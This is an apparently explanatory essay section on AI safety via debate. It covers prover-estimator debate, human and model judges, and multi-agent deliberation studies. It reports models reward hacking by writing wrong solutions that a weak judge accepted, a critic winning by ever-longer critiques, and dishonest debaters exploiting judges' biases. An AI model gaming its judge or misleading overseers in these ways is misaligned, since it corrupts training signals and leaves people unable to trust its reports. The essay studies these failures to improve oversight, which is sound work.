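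Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the single path but change the challenger's job. The "prover" makes the argument, and the "estimator" only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. The prover states an answer and breaks it into sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
3. The prover chooses one sub-claim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right.
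4. The prover breaks that sub-claim down, and the estimator gives probabilities for the new parts. If these imply a different probability for the sub-claim, the prover gains points for having named the direction of the error and loses points for having named the wrong one.
5. They repeat this until the last round, when a human judges the remaining claim and the program scores the estimator's probability against her verdict.

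In the example about primes, the estimator rates the conclusion as false and gives each of the three sub-claims a one in three chance of being the false one. The chance is one in nine for each claim one level down, and one in 729 for each claim at the bottom. The prover picks a bottom claim and challenges its probability of being true, 728/729, as too low. The human nearly always finds the claim true, and the prover gains 1/729 of a point. In one debate out of 729, the claim is false, and the prover loses 728/729 of a point. Over many debates these gains and losses cancel out, so the dishonest prover gains nothing from an argument that would have won almost every debate under the old rules.

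A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a sound argument by asserting that one of the 729 true claims is false and that it can't identify which one. The honest prover then gains only 1/729 of a point per debate, a very weak reward for being right.

This is why the guarantee needs a stability condition. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its sub-claims can't greatly change its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε. When a conclusion needs all three of its sub-claims, ρ is 3. When any two of three true sub-claims would be enough, ρ is 1.5, because two of them have to fail together to change the conclusion.

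Suppose every claim on the six-level map needs only two of its three sub-claims. An estimator that rates the conclusion false must then rate at least two sub-claims false, so it must give at least one of them at least a two in three chance of being false. The honest prover follows that sub-claim and repeats the choice at each level. At the bottom, the estimator's error is at least (2/3)^6, or 64/729, so the honest prover earns 64 times as much as before.

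Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

For an argument with d levels, they proved two results about the prover's average score:

- honest prover with a stable argument: at least 1 / ρ^(d+1)
- any prover: at most (share of its answers that are right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

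The first result holds for all but a small share of questions, provided the prover can answer every sub-claim. The second requires a good estimator, and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. Together, they mean training on this game should reward a prover for answering correctly. The second result doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover can never gain by making an unstable argument. However, honest provers with unstable arguments also lose.

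The computation required by the estimator also limits how many sub-claims each claim in the map can have. It includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per claim. This factor is 1,536 for three sub-claims and about 11 billion for ten.

Mathematical proofs are usually unstable in this sense, because one wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates could require Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use the estimator for the rest. The case for closing the high street would be unstable if it required higher takings, punctual buses and clear ambulance access all at once, and more stable if it rested on trials in a dozen towns.

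The guarantee holds on average, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. It also assumes the human's verdict in the last round is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to later work. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

### What human judges do with a debate

Early experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assigned the model the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the results from 2023 and 2024, in which judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

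Part of that advantage came from debaters showing the judge evidence. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and others, debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. Later that year, when Zachary Kenton and others gave judges and debaters the same information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The councillor's situation is closer to the first experiment, since she hasn't seen the council's records.

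People can also easily outperform an adviser who is wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic arrangement with 192 people and difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually right, but after discussing the questions with it, they were less accurate than GPT-4 alone. They would have done better to accept every answer. Half of them read arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. This didn't improve accuracy overall, but an exploratory result showed that it did on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, which matter most for checking.

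The largest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which had 507 participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most participants, such as supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between the statements before and after reading.

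| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 16-point gain that Carro and colleagues report is weaker evidence than it seems for their view that debate corrects people's mistaken beliefs. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its average would have risen by nearly nine points if everyone had guessed at random after reading. The percentages imply that the group had 92 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the final score of about 47% to 67%. Debate may have helped, but this group didn't clearly end up doing better than chance.

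Voting helped more. When groups also talked after reading the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, though only about a quarter of judgments were that confident. A council could send the uncertain cases to somebody with time to investigate.

The way a debater presents a case can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about detective stories. Changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had chosen presentations that had already swayed at least one AI model, so the effect would probably be smaller in an average debate.

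### When the judge is also a model

A training run can involve many thousands of debates, too many for people to judge, so researchers often use a weaker model as the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct.

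The critic helped in three of the five pairs, raising scores by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with when the judge heard only from the solver. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without checking it. Most of the benefit came from a single critique. Further rounds of argument, which follow a longer path through the argument tree, made no measurable difference, so the method can be run with less computation.

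A trained debater may behave differently, because training rewards whatever wins. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

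The critic needed a word limit, though. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Their 150-word limit worked, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated objections.

In Carro and colleagues' trial, model judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models had much less room to improve than the people, since they usually had the right answer already.

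Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some of them to hold a false general belief about the topic. When the panel had to reach agreement, discussion lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority often gave way, especially when they were right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, which did not have to agree. Glassbox avoids forced agreement because its judges decide by majority vote, but similar judges may still share the same mistake.

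### Questions without an answer key

A program can check the answers to maths and programming problems, so debates about them are needed only to test debate itself. Questions such as which of two research plans is better are harder to settle. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

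The researchers' 77% agreement was on pairs they felt strongly about, after they had discussed their disagreements, so they probably agree less often on ordinary pairs. The 60% is weak evidence that Fable 5 can judge research at all, because a model that guessed would score at least that high on 92 pairs about one time in 25, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often.

Even a score of 100% would show only that a model shares the researchers' preferences. Like the graders of intelligence reports, the researchers might prefer a proposal that turned out not to work.

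Other researchers have had groups of models discuss political questions, on which people can reasonably disagree. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, covering 12 topics from citizens' assemblies and 11 model configurations. The agents were respectful and gave reasons for their views about as well as people do.

The more interesting measure was whether discussion made the group's reasons and choices fit together better. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options, before and after the discussion. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their considerations are and how similar their rankings are, using correlations from −1 to 1. The score is

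consistency = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

If two councillors' views on traffic and trade correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.7, the gap is 0.1 and their score is 0.8. If their rankings correlate at only 0.2, their score falls to −0.2, because similar reasons led them to quite different choices. Two councillors who disagree in both their views and their rankings can still score well, since the measure doesn't reward agreement.

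Flechtner found that the model groups' consistency improved only slightly. The gains depended on the topic and came more from practical questions than ethical ones. The groups also began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. The models' views moved further apart during discussion, whereas people's views usually converge. Polite, well-justified discussion is therefore weak evidence that a group of models has worked through a disagreement. These agents had no judge to persuade, so the result applies less to debate than to leaving a value-laden decision to a panel of models.

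### AI debaters and the human debate sites

Many of the problems that held back the human debate sites disappear when models do the arguing. The Diablo Canyon map took about 8,000 hours of work, while models can write both sides of a debate with little human labor and show the judge only the disputed path. If the planner's model repeated her takings claim in other words, it would use up some of its limited space, and its opponent could point out the repetition.

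Participants' willingness to map their arguments is also no longer a problem. Few people do it unless they have to satisfy a particular reader, but an AI debater always has such a reader, because the judge's verdict determines its reward. Unlike a Kialo user, who can lose interest and leave without answering the best objection to her claim, a model in training has to continue, and it loses points if the judge notices that it ignored a good objection.

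The Deliberatorium relied on moderators to keep posts in order, whereas a program can enforce a debate's turns and word limits. Somebody still has to choose the limits, as Kenton and colleagues found when their critic began to win by writing more. Choosing them takes less work than moderating every post, but an error in the rules affects every debate.

The judge remains a weak point, and training may make matters worse because an AI debater gets thousands of scored attempts to learn what sways the judge. Ten members of a shopkeepers' association can distort a vote on Kialo, but they don't get that much practice at swaying the other voters. The main advantage of debate over a single adviser is that an opponent can expose a misleading argument, but this helps only if the judge recognises the better reply. Two equally skilled debaters may also both make misleading arguments.

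Debate sites never compared their scores with the facts, and AI debate doesn't provide that comparison either. Researchers had the correct answers, so they noticed that the Gemini model was winning with wrong solutions. If the same thing happened in debates about street closures, the rewards would rise and nobody would have an answer key to reveal the errors.

A debate also needs evidence that the debaters can't invent. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. One model might say that the trial closure took place in December and the other that it was in May. The debate has then narrowed the question to something the councillor can look up, which is an improvement on a long memo, but she needs a calendar that neither model wrote. If the remaining question is instead what an hour of a bus passenger's time is worth, she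 has nothing to look up and has to decide for herself.
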